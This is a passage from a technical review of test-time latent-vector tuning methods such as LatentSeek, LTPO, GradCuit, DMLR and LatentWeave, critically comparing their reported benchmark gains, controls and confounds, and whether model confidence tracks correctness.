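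Using LatentSeek with the answer key and up to 256 updates per problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 82.8% on MATH-500 and solved seven AIME problems. Li and colleagues compare this with 81.8% and six problems from a published search that used 256 samples. But that search chose its answers with a reward model and had no access to the key, so LatentSeek had a large advantage.

#### Where to tune, and whether the direction matters

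LatentSeek normally tunes the opening of an answer. When Li and colleagues tuned a stretch starting 40% of the way through instead, the average gain over chain-of-thought on GSM8K fell from 12.7 points to 5.2. The text before that stretch doesn't change, so any error in the opening steps remains.

To test whether the gradient mattered, Li and colleagues shifted the initial vectors once by random noise and had the model answer. Accuracy was slightly below chain-of-thought, at about 72% with boxed answers and 61% with JSON. They conclude that LatentSeek's gains come from the gradient. However, the noise version makes one ungraded attempt, while LatentSeek can try again up to ten times, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of retrying.

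### LTPO

Ye and colleagues presented LTPO at ICLR 2026. Their untuned-placeholder control uses the same prompt and placeholder tokens as LTPO but leaves the vectors at their starting values. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks, then the total number of problems solved on the two AIME exams.

| Model | Chain-of-thought (%) | Untuned placeholders (%) | LTPO (%) | AIME problems solved out of 60, in the same order |
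|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 2, 4, 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 46.4 | 2, 1, 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.5 | 54.4 | 56.8 | 6, 7, 9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 6, 2, 6 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt and placeholders alone account for 3.6 of the 6.3 points that LTPO gains over chain-of-thought. Most of those 3.6 points come from ASDiv-Aug, a set of elementary word problems, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 89.5% before any tuning.

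The averages give each benchmark equal weight, so one AIME problem counts as much as 44 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B scored 16.67% with LTPO and 10.00% with chain-of-thought, or five problems against three. Across all four models and both years of AIME, LTPO solved 28 of 240 problems, compared with 14 for the untuned placeholders and 16 for chain-of-thought. The 14 extra problems account for about three quarters of LTPO's average lead over the placeholders. For a score near 10% on 30 problems, the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, or 1.6 problems, so a difference of two or three problems on one year's AIME could easily be due to chance.

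On the three larger benchmarks, LTPO beat the untuned placeholders in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 1.2 points, which suggests a small but real effect. But Ye and colleagues chose separate settings for each model and benchmark, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05 and starting noise from 1 to 20. For GSM8K and ASDiv-Aug, they picked the settings on 200 training problems. For MATH-500 and AIME, which have no training set, they started from settings that worked on GSM8K and made "minimal adjustments", possibly using the test problems.

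They also ran Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings on every benchmark. The average fell only from 48.7% to 46.8%, which they take as a sign of robustness. Their comparison leaves out the untuned placeholders, and including them changes how to interpret the result.

| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | ASDiv-Aug (%) | AIME problems out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned placeholders | 80.7 | 46.2 | 89.5 | 4 |
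| LTPO, fixed settings | 80.3 | 45.8 | 88.1 | 6 |
| LTPO, settings chosen per benchmark | 81.3 | 49.0 | 89.7 | 7 |

With fixed settings, LTPO did slightly worse than the untuned placeholders on all three larger benchmarks, and its higher average comes from two AIME problems. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed settings always use eight vectors, while the number otherwise varies by benchmark. Still, for this model, the advantage of tuning depends largely on choosing the right settings for each benchmark.

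The tests of $k$, the number of top tokens in the confidence score, are consistent with this interpretation. On ASDiv-Aug, both Llama models scored lower at every tested value of $k$ than they did with untuned placeholders in the main results. LTPO's accuracy also stayed steady as the number of vectors grew, whereas SoftCoT's fell sharply with more than four.

#### Time and answer length

Averaged over GSM8K and the two AIME exams, LTPO took 20.8 seconds per problem with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 41.3 seconds for chain-of-thought and 526 to 543 seconds for LatentSeek, depending on the prompt. Tuning took only 1.9 seconds per problem on AIME 2024. LTPO saved time by generating fewer tokens than chain-of-thought, averaging 1,420 against 2,886.

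Shorter answers may also explain some of the extra AIME problems solved. Ye and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Chain-of-thought answers averaged 2,886 tokens, so some probably reached the limit before giving a result.

The token limit matters most for Qwen3 14B, which can reason at length. With 4,096 tokens, ordinary chain-of-thought solved 6 of the 60 AIME problems (10%). When Ye and colleagues raised the limit to 64,000, chain-of-thought solved 45 (75%) and LTPO solved 48. The longer limit added 39 problems, and tuning added three more, two of them on the 2025 exam.

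*LaTER* (2026), a study of a different latent reasoning method, supports the higher baseline. Its chain-of-thought run with Qwen3 14B also scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, with answers averaging roughly 16,000 tokens. The original tests limited answers to a quarter of that length, so they mostly measured how well the model could finish early. Ye and colleagues don't report a result with untuned placeholders at the longer limit, so the three extra problems could come from LTPO's prompt, its tuning or chance.

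#### Beyond mathematics

Ye and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require common knowledge, and on a set of date-calculation problems. On StrategyQA, LTPO gained less than one point over chain-of-thought with either model. On the date problems, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.0% with Llama and from 64.4% to 76.4% with Qwen. The 12-point gain is among the largest in the study, but these tests again lack the untuned-placeholder control, and on ASDiv-Aug the prompt alone produced a gain nearly as large.

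### GradCuit

Yu and colleagues released GradCuit in August 2026. They tested five models on three benchmarks, using both boxed and JSON answers, for a total of 30 settings.

| Method | Average accuracy over 30 settings (%) |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection (one chance to revise) | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.9 |
| Best of 5, graded by the model | 60.1 |
| LatentSeek | 60.8 |
| Self-consistency (majority of 5) | 62.1 |
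| GradCuit | 64.5 |

GradCuit had the highest score in 23 of the 30 settings. It leads self-consistency by 2.4 points, but the voting rule may have lowered self-consistency's score. Yu and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if they matched character for character, so votes for 1/2 and 0.5 would be counted separately. They ran each setting once.

Self-consistency always generates five answers per problem, while GradCuit averaged between 1.3 and 5.0, depending on the setting, and stopped when the model accepted its own answer. GradCuit's count excludes the backward passes and the checking of each answer, which can take up to 8,192 tokens.

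As with LatentSeek, some of GradCuit's gain probably comes from retrying answers that a program could not read. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. With boxed answers, chain-of-thought scored only 17.7% with Llama 3.2 3B and 20.7% with Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that many responses contained no valid choice. GradCuit, which treats an unreadable answer as wrong and tries again, scored 30.3% and 31.3%. The JSON format had a similar effect on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 73.0% with boxed answers and 43.4% with JSON. GradCuit raised the JSON score to 68.6%, and self-consistency, which discards unreadable answers, raised it to 68.4%.

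GradCuit was less sensitive to its learning rate than LatentSeek was. On MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 3B, Yu and colleagues tried seven rates for each method. GradCuit's accuracy ranged from 51.4% to 53.8% and LatentSeek's from 47.6% to 51.8%. GradCuit scored higher at every rate.

#### What random movement achieves

In tests with boxed answers, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. One version inserts the stock sentence about solving the problem step by step and never updates its vectors. Another moves the vectors in random directions as a control. The right-hand column covers the two Llama models and Qwen3 4B, the three models in their separate comparison of random movement with LatentSeek.

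| Version | All five models (%) | Three models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 60.5 | 55.9 |
| Stock sentence, no updates | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Stock sentence, random directions | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Full GradCuit | 66.6 | 64.0 |

On the three models, random movement recovers 4.7 of the 8.1 points (58%) that GradCuit gains over chain-of-thought. It also scores slightly higher than LatentSeek, which reaches 60.3%, even though LatentSeek follows a gradient.

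The random version uses the model's verdict to decide when to stop, but not to choose a direction. If the model rejects its answer, the program moves the vectors at random and the model tries again, up to ten times. Random movement therefore benefits from repeated attempts and self-checking, which the version without updates lacks. Best-of-5 also combines repeated attempts with the same checking, and it scored only 57.3% on these three models. But it samples with more randomness and omits the stock sentence, so comparing it with random movement doesn't isolate the effect of moving the vectors.

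The random steps also change a typical number by only about 0.000005. Yu and colleagues store the vectors in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding would usually erase such a change in any number larger than about 0.002. If most of the numbers in these hidden states are larger than that, the random version hardly moved the vectors. Tiny differences can still alter a long greedy answer by changing which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. In that case, the control would mainly measure what a model gains from rewriting its answer until one scores high enough by the model's own log-probability.

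The full method beat random movement in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other, scoring 2.4 points higher on average. This is fairly consistent evidence that the gradient updates help. It doesn't establish that their direction is responsible, because they also move the vectors about 200 times as far as the random steps do. Testing random steps of equal length would separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

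### Different scores for the same method

All three teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH-500 with almost the same instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, but their results for LatentSeek differ sharply. A fourth team, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), tested LatentSeek on MATH-500 as part of an independent rerun in *Beyond Confidence*.

| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, chain-of-thought | GSM8K, LatentSeek | MATH-500, chain-of-thought | MATH-500, LatentSeek |
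|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.2 | 78.5 | 47.6 | 54.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | 76.9 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.6 | 50.6 | 56.8 |
| Gu and colleagues | – | – | 47.4 | 49.4 |

Different teams found that LatentSeek raised the GSM8K score by 28 points, lowered it by 24 or raised it by 1. Their chain-of-thought scores alone differ by more than 30 points, more than any gain in the table. The teams used different length limits and different programs to extract the final answer, and either difference could produce such a gap. Li and colleagues also gave LatentSeek their extra formatting reward for this model and prompt. If Ye and colleagues ran the public code without that reward, that would help explain why they found so little improvement.

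Results for Qwen2.5 7B are much closer. With boxed answers, Li and colleagues found that LatentSeek raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.9% to 90.1%, and Ye and colleagues found a rise from 88.6% to 89.5%. Qwen models follow the boxed format reliably, so there are fewer formatting errors to fix.

Every team found that LatentSeek raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH-500, with gains of 2 to 7 points. The LatentSeek and GradCuit papers share four authors, so Yu and colleagues' result isn't an independent replication. Wang and colleagues left this model out of their AIME tests because it performed too poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about gains of one or two AIME problems.

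#### An outside rerun

Gu and colleagues, who work at other institutions, tested LatentSeek and LTPO on MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and two further sets of mathematics and science problems, using the official code and published settings where available. They also ran SLOT, which uses backpropagation to make the question more probable. This makes it the only method in the table that directly maximises a token log-probability. The last column shows results for their own method, TASCO.

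| Average over five benchmarks (%) | Chain-of-thought | LatentSeek | LTPO | SLOT | TASCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 22.0 | 26.6 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 31.2 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 29.7 |

Both LatentSeek and LTPO improved the average for every model, so this outside test supports their basic claim. The gains were small, at 1.0 and 1.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that also appears in the original papers.

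For AIME 2024, Gu and colleagues averaged eight sampled runs, which reduces noise. LTPO raised Llama's score from 7.5% to 11.3%, or from an average of 2.3 problems out of 30 to 3.4. Ye and colleagues had reported a rise from two problems to five in a single greedy run. LatentSeek lowered Llama's score to 3.3%, or one problem, and also scored below chain-of-thought with the larger Qwen model.

LTPO's biggest gain in the rerun was on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 58.6%. Gu and colleagues didn't test LTPO's prompt with untuned placeholders, so the prompt's wording could explain part of this gain too.

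TASCO tunes one set of 20 vectors for a whole benchmark, not a new set for each question. It uses backpropagation to lower the entropy of the model's output, a confidence score, and to keep that confidence steady when the vectors shift slightly. The shared set outperformed all three methods that tune separately for every question, on average and with every model, though Gu and colleagues had more reason to optimise their own method than its rivals. With Qwen2.5-Math 7B, vectors tuned on one benchmark also beat chain-of-thought on the others tested. At least for these models, much of the available improvement seems to come from a general change in how the model answers, which doesn't require tuning to the individual question.

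## Results on models that take images

A model that takes images divides the picture into small patches. A visual encoder turns the patches into vectors of the same width as a token embedding, which join the words of the question in one sequence. Later tokens can attend to these vectors but don't have to. Much of an answer is predictable from the words already written, so a model can produce fluent text while making little use of the picture. Liu and colleagues measured how much each written token depended on the image by comparing its log-probability under the original image and under an altered one. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, only a few tokens depended strongly on the image. Answers that relied more on the image were more often correct.

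Anything that directs the model back to the picture may raise accuracy, so a gain after tuning may not come from higher confidence. DMLR (Liu and colleagues) adds image patches while it tunes. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds image content into the vectors before tuning them for confidence. *LatentWeave* uses a verifier and a separately trained helper model. *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the probability of the model's answer with a measure of attention to the image. *MILR* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tunes vectors for generating images, using an outside judge. All five keep the main model frozen and use a policy gradient, and none maximises the average token log-probability.

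| Method | Insertion site | What the policy gradient raises | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMLR | Input embeddings | A confidence score at the vectors' positions | Extra image patches |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input embeddings | The fall in entropy from one vector to the next | Vectors made to resemble image patches |
| *LatentWeave* | Final hidden states | A verifier's checks on the whole answer | A helper model trained on labelled data |
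| Ma and colleagues | Final hidden states | The answer's log-probability with the image minus without it, and attention to the image | A vote over 17 answers |
| MILR | Final hidden states | An outside evaluator's score for the image | None |

### Adding image patches during tuning

DMLR updates its four vectors 15 times, using the truncated-entropy score described earlier. Each round also includes a search for useful patches:

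1. For each vector, the program picks the two image patches that the vector attends to most.
2. It inserts copies of them next to the vector, along with the best patches so far, and recomputes the score.
3. If the score beats its previous best, the new patches become the best ones. Otherwise the program discards them.

A patch stays because it makes the model more certain. Nothing checks whether it shows what the question asks about.

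Liu and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 8 billion weights on seven benchmarks of mathematics, visual detail and science. Accuracy rose in all 42 comparisons with the untuned models, by 2.3 percentage points on average and by 3.7 points on MathVision, where the gain was largest. In the same tests, a method called ICoT, which inserts image patches into written reasoning and tunes nothing, raised accuracy by 1.1 points, so about half of the improvement is available without tuning.

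A further test shows how much the patches contribute once the vectors are tuned.

| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, no patches | 62.7 | 32.1 | 68.7 | 53.6 |
| Tuning, all patches | 62.1 | 32.7 | 67.6 | 52.7 |
| Tuning, selected patches | 63.4 | 34.0 | 69.4 | 54.9 |

Inserting the selected patches adds a little over one point on average, while inserting every patch slightly lowers scores overall. Liu and colleagues don't name the model or give its untuned scores, and they include no control with untuned placeholders. The test isolates the effect of the patches but doesn't show how much the tuning contributes.

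The untuned scores are also unusually low. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.7% on MathVista untuned and 59.1% with DMLR. The same model scored 65.9% untuned in *LatentWeave* and 67.8% with chain-of-thought in Ma and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues limited every image to a small maximum size, which may explain part of the gap.

Other teams found smaller benefits. When Ma and colleagues ran DMLR on six benchmarks, average accuracy fell by 0.3 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rose by 0.3 with InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang and colleagues tried it on three small tests that Liu and colleagues hadn't used, covering counting, visual puzzles and the reflectance of surfaces. Across four models, the average change was −0.1 points.

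A correct answer after tuning can also come with poor reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is how many edges of a cube a beetle walks along before it returns to its starting point. The untuned model answered 8. With DMLR it correctly answered 6, but its explanation was that each face has four edges, which doesn't lead to 6.

### Visual vectors that lose their influence

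Some models learn to produce continuous visual vectors before they answer. The training pulls each vector towards the relevant region of the image and raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-VL-7B during this training. The vectors grew steadily more similar to the relevant regions, but accuracy fluctuated and was no higher after 2,500 steps than after 500.

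Zhang and colleagues then gave the vectors from each stage of training to the original, untrained model. Its accuracy rose steadily as the vectors improved, so they contained useful information that the trained model wasn't using. During training, attention had shifted from the vectors to the image itself, and the first vector increasingly predicted only the marker that ends the run of vectors. Zhang and colleagues call such vectors "silenced". They attribute this to the model still being able to read the image directly, which makes it easier to improve the answer by that route during training. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes the same bypass and blocks the direct route to the image.

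Other studies of trained models also found that the vectors often matter little. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that replacing them with random noise barely changed the answers. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) covers four trained systems, and on every benchmark at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within 2 points. The vectors did matter in a differently trained model from *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), where replacing the eight that the answer attends to most lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59.

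Even when visual vectors help, their content may not be the reason. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) looked at questions that trained models answered correctly only with their vectors. With the vectors removed and attention concentrated on fewer parts of the image, the models answered 36% to 47% of those questions correctly. Concentrating attention on random parts worked about as well.

### Aligning vectors with the image, then tuning for confidence

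Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict in training by freezing the weights and tuning four vectors for each question in two stages.

The alignment stage ranks the image patches by how much attention the question's tokens pay to them. Each vector $h_k$ gets its own set $P_k$ of two highly ranked patches and its own set $N_k$ of four low-ranked ones. Five gradient steps then raise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\sum_{v \in P_k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_k, v)/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in P_k \cup N_k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_k, v)/\tau}},$$

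where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. This pulls each vector towards its relevant patches and away from the others. The formula doesn't contain the model's output probabilities, so any gain from this stage comes from added image evidence.

The confidence stage makes 15 updates with random noise, as DMLR does, but uses a different score. If $E_k$ is the entropy over the ten most probable tokens at the $k$-th vector, the reward is

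$$R = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max(0,\; E_k - E_{k+1}).$$

The aim is for the model to become more certain with each vector. But the printed formula doesn't favour steady progress. Entropies that fall evenly from 2 to 0 over four vectors give a reward of 0.67, while entropies of 2, 0, 2 and 0 give 1.33. The highest possible reward with four vectors is 1.54, but Zhang and colleagues report rewards between about 5 and 13, so their program must scale the reward or calculate it differently.

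Across eight benchmarks and four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy in 31 of 32 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

| Average gain over the untuned model (points) | DMLR | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| VLAA-Thinking-7B | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 2.3 | 5.9 |

Three of the benchmarks have 150 questions or fewer, including the visual puzzles, where R1-OneVision gained 14 points. Without those three, the average gain over all four models drops from 4.1 to 3.4 points.

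#### What each stage adds

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy (%) | MMVP | HallusionBench | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 68.7 | 65.4 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Alignment only | 72.0 | 66.3 | 53.0 | 37.1 |
| Alignment and confidence | 73.0 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 38.2 |

On MMVP, which tests fine visual detail, alignment accounts for 10 of the 13 extra correct answers. The confidence stage matters more on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which require university-level knowledge, but its effect is small. MMMU accuracy averaged 53.9% over three random seeds, which reduces the stage's contribution from 1.3 points to 0.9.

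Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that replaced their reward with a plain reduction in entropy, the confidence score most closely related to the average token log-probability. Its accuracy was 71.7% on MMVP and 66.7% on HallusionBench. If this version kept the alignment stage, it got one fewer answer right on MMVP and four more on HallusionBench than alignment alone. Nearly all of its benefit would then come from the image content.

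The model did worse on some MMMU questions after the confidence stage, mostly calculations whose exact result wasn't among the options. With alignment alone, it tended to pick the nearest option, which was often right, but after the confidence stage it settled on a wrong one.

#### Removing, corrupting and swapping the vectors

Zhang and colleagues interfered with the tuned vectors in several ways to check whether the answers depend on them. They ran the same tests on LVR, a model trained to produce visual vectors.

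| Change in accuracy (points) | MMVP | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors removed | −4.3 | −1.9 |
| Strong noise added | −5.7 | −3.5 |
| Vectors from another question | −7.0 | −5.3 |

In LVR, none of these changes moved accuracy by more than one point. Removing the tuned vectors only measures the gain from tuning again, because the frozen model without them is the original model. Swapping in another question's vectors is more informative. The model then performs worse than it does with no vectors, so its answers do depend on what the vectors contain.

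The vectors could still contain little more than a copy of the picture. Alignment makes each vector resemble patches of its own image, so swapping vectors between images gives the model evidence from the wrong image. Inserting the selected patches directly, without tuning, would show whether the vectors contain anything more.

The method took 3.72 seconds per MMVP question, compared with 2.92 for the untuned model and 7.87 for DMLR. Tuning delayed the first word of the answer by 2.3 seconds, but total time rose by only 0.8 seconds because the answers were shorter.

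### A verifier and a trained helper

*LatentWeave*, released in October 2026, tunes the final hidden states of the whole answer in four segments. For each update, it samples four continuations, and a fixed verifier checks each one's reasoning, final answer, completeness and understanding of the question. The update favours the tokens of any continuation that scores above the average of the other three. This average serves as a baseline, which LTPO lacks. With six updates per segment, each question requires 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 scored answers.

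WEAVEGen, a helper model with 2 billion weights, also writes some reasoning steps as text and adds them to the prompt. It learned to write them from answers that LatentWeave had refined on labelled training questions, so the complete system includes knowledge from that training even though the main model stays frozen.

LatentWeave raised the scores of all five models tested on all seven benchmarks. The largest, Qwen3.6-27B, went from 75.3% to 81.9% on MathVision, so the gains aren't limited to weak models. Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B separate the parts:

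| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | MMMU | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 65.9 | 56.9 | 80.6 |
| Helper only | 68.5 | 59.2 | 84.1 |
| Best of 96, same verifier | 69.5 | – | – |
| Tuning only | 71.5 | 60.9 | 86.2 |
| Tuning and helper | 72.0 | 63.2 | 88.9 |

Choosing the best of 96 ordinary samples gains 3.6 points on MathVista without tuning. Tuning with the same number of scored answers adds 2.1 points, and the helper adds another 0.5. All of these gains depend on the verifier's scores or the helper's training, not on raising the model's own probabilities.

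The full method scored as many answers as best-of-96 but used more time and memory. It took 52 seconds per question and 41 gigabytes, compared with 31 seconds and 21 gigabytes for best-of-96. At the same speed, best-of-N could sample and score about 160 ordinary answers in 52 seconds. The reported token counts are hard to reconcile. Best-of-96 used 5,600 tokens per question, or 58 per answer, while a majority vote over eight answers used 350 per answer. If the 96 answers were that short, they may have had little room for reasoning.

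A separate set of tests varied the number of updates and the segment length. At the default settings, MathVista accuracy in those tests was about 68%, compared with 72.0% in the main results. The two sets of tests may have used different questions, but the gap is larger than tuning's lead over best-of-96.

### Separate rewards for seeing and reasoning

Ma and colleagues (September 2026) note that a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning, and that a single reward doesn't show which. Their method tunes the final hidden states for the first half of an answer and applies different rewards to different tokens.

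The program finds the tokens that depend on the image by blacking out random patches and measuring how much each token's log-probability changes. The most sensitive 40% receive a visual reward, which is positive when the model attends to the image more for a new answer than it did for the original. Of the remaining tokens, the 40% with the highest entropy receive a reasoning reward. A penalty keeps the vectors near their starting values.

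The reasoning reward comes from the model's own probabilities. For a short final answer $c$, image $I$ and question $q$, it starts from

$$S(c) = \log p(c \mid I, q) - \log p(c \mid q).$$

Subtracting the second term removes credit for answers that are already likely without the image. Suppose option B has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.5 without it, while option C has 0.3 and 0.1. The reward is then 0.18 for B and 1.10 for C, even though B is twice as likely as C with the image. Maximising this reward is therefore different from maximising the log-probability of the answer.

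The program generates four new answers in each of four rounds, then takes the most common answer among these 16 and the original. Ma and colleagues also allowed the sampling methods 16 new answers.

| Average over six benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| Majority vote | 66.8 | 68.3 |
| Best-of-N | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning reward, no tuning | 67.7 | 69.1 |
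| Full method | 69.0 | 69.4 |

Choosing among ordinary samples by reasoning reward, without any tuning, gives half of the improvement for Qwen and about three quarters for InternVL. Tuning the vectors and adding the visual reward together contribute the remaining 1.3 points for Qwen and 0.3 for InternVL. In one case where tuning helped, the model first counted one dog in a room, then found a second one partly hidden behind the couch.

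Swapping the two rewards tests whether it matters which tokens receive which reward. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen scored 63.7% with chain-of-thought, 66.3% with the rewards swapped and 67.5% with the correct assignment, so most of the gain remained after the swap. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, the swap removed nearly two thirds of the gain.

### Image generation with an outside judge

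Mi and colleagues apply the same approach to image generation in a method called MILR. The model, Janus-Pro, writes a text plan and then generates the image token by token. MILR tunes the final hidden states for the first 20% of the text and the first 2% of the image tokens. In the main results, the reward is the score from the benchmark's own evaluator, so MILR optimizes the same score that the benchmark uses to grade it. The search can stop once that score is high enough.

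The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Choosing the best of 20 images gave a score of 0.91. Mi and colleagues then replaced the evaluator with others, including Janus-Pro itself.

| Source of the reward | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Janus-Pro itself | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
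| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Several specialised models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| The benchmark's evaluator | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

When Janus-Pro judged its own images, tuning barely helped on GenEval but achieved part of the improvement on the other two benchmarks. On GenEval's counting questions, tuning lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.50 with Janus-Pro as the judge and raised it to 0.90 with the benchmark's evaluator. A model that draws the wrong number of objects may also miscount them when it checks the picture. The benchmark's evaluator also makes mistakes, and it gave high rewards to some images with objects in the wrong positions.

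## Whether a higher probability means a better answer

Raising a model's confidence in its output helps only if confident answers are more often right, including answers that a search has made confident. The case for the method has three steps:

1. Among a model's ordinary answers, correct ones tend to receive higher probability than wrong ones.
2. This still holds among answers reached by deliberately raising the probability.
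3. So raising the probability improves the answers.

Reasonable evidence links higher probability to better quality in ordinary answers, though there is less evidence for average token log-probability than for other scores. The link often weakens or reverses once a program starts optimising the score.

### Confidence and correctness in ordinary answers

Tuning depends on whether better answers to the same question get higher probabilities than worse ones. This is slightly different from calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. An overconfident model is poorly calibrated but could still rank its answers well. Studies that sample many answers and pick the one the model is most confident in test this ranking directly.

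Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, sampled 64 responses per problem from Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the source of MATH-500. One of their scores, negative perplexity, ranks responses in the same order as average token log-probability. On problems of difficulty level 4, it did not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. It also favoured responses that contained no answer, often because they repeated themselves, stopped early or rambled. On a second set of problems, longer responses tended to score higher, which would be expected if predictable filler raises the average.

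Kang and colleagues had more success with self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. For $n$ written tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ entries, it is

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_i(v)\big).$$

Self-certainty is, apart from a constant, LTPO's confidence formula with $k$ set to the whole vocabulary and applied to written tokens instead of the positions of the latent vectors. Correct answers scored higher on it on average, and length made little difference.

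| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K, 8 samples | GSM8K, 64 samples | MATH, 8 samples | MATH, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readable answer | 82.1 | 82.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3 | 88.9 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 89.4 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 |

Picking the most confident answer beats taking the first one, but voting works better still. On MATH with 64 samples, voting adds 14.3 points over the first answer, while picking the answer with the highest self-certainty adds 7.6.

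Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, tested DeepConf, which applies LTPO's top-$k$ formula to the written reasoning. Weighting 512 votes by each answer's average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Measuring confidence over only the last 2,048 tokens and keeping only the most confident tenth of the answers raised accuracy above that of a plain majority vote in 11 of the 14 combinations and lowered it in three, with an average gain of 2.3 points. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-8B improved from 69.6% to 83.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

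Confidence near the end of an answer seems to predict accuracy better than confidence averaged over the whole answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that confidence in the last few tokens correlated most strongly with accuracy. LTPO and DMLR measure confidence before the answer begins, so this evidence supports them only indirectly.

### What changes when a program optimises the score

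Picking from samples can only return text the model would have written anyway, but tuning the vectors can produce text unlike any ordinary sample. Nobody has measured how confidence relates to correctness in such text. A confidence score also depends on length, repetition and stock phrasing, and a search will change whichever of these raises the score most easily.

Even without tuning, selecting strongly for confidence can favor worse answers. Kang and colleagues grouped samples by final answer and chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. More samples bring in more rare answers, and a rare answer needs only one unusually confident sample to get the highest average.

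A similar problem appeared earlier in machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched for the translation with the highest total probability under a model and found that it was often empty. Shorter texts tend to have a higher total probability, so an empty translation can score higher than a good long one. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the most likely text still tends to be repetitive, as Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model gives it a higher probability, so each further repetition can raise the average.

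### A wrong answer pushed from 0.7 to 0.95

Suppose that, on the merchant problem from the chain-of-thought section, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong answer, $96, and 0.3 to the right answer, $125. Tuning then raises the probability of the leading answer, $96, to 0.95. For simplicity, this example treats each answer as a single choice.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the leading answer | −0.357 | −0.051 |
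| Entropy | 0.611 | 0.199 |
| Greedy answer | $96 | $96 |
| Chance that one sample is right | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that a majority of five samples is right | 16% | 0.1% |
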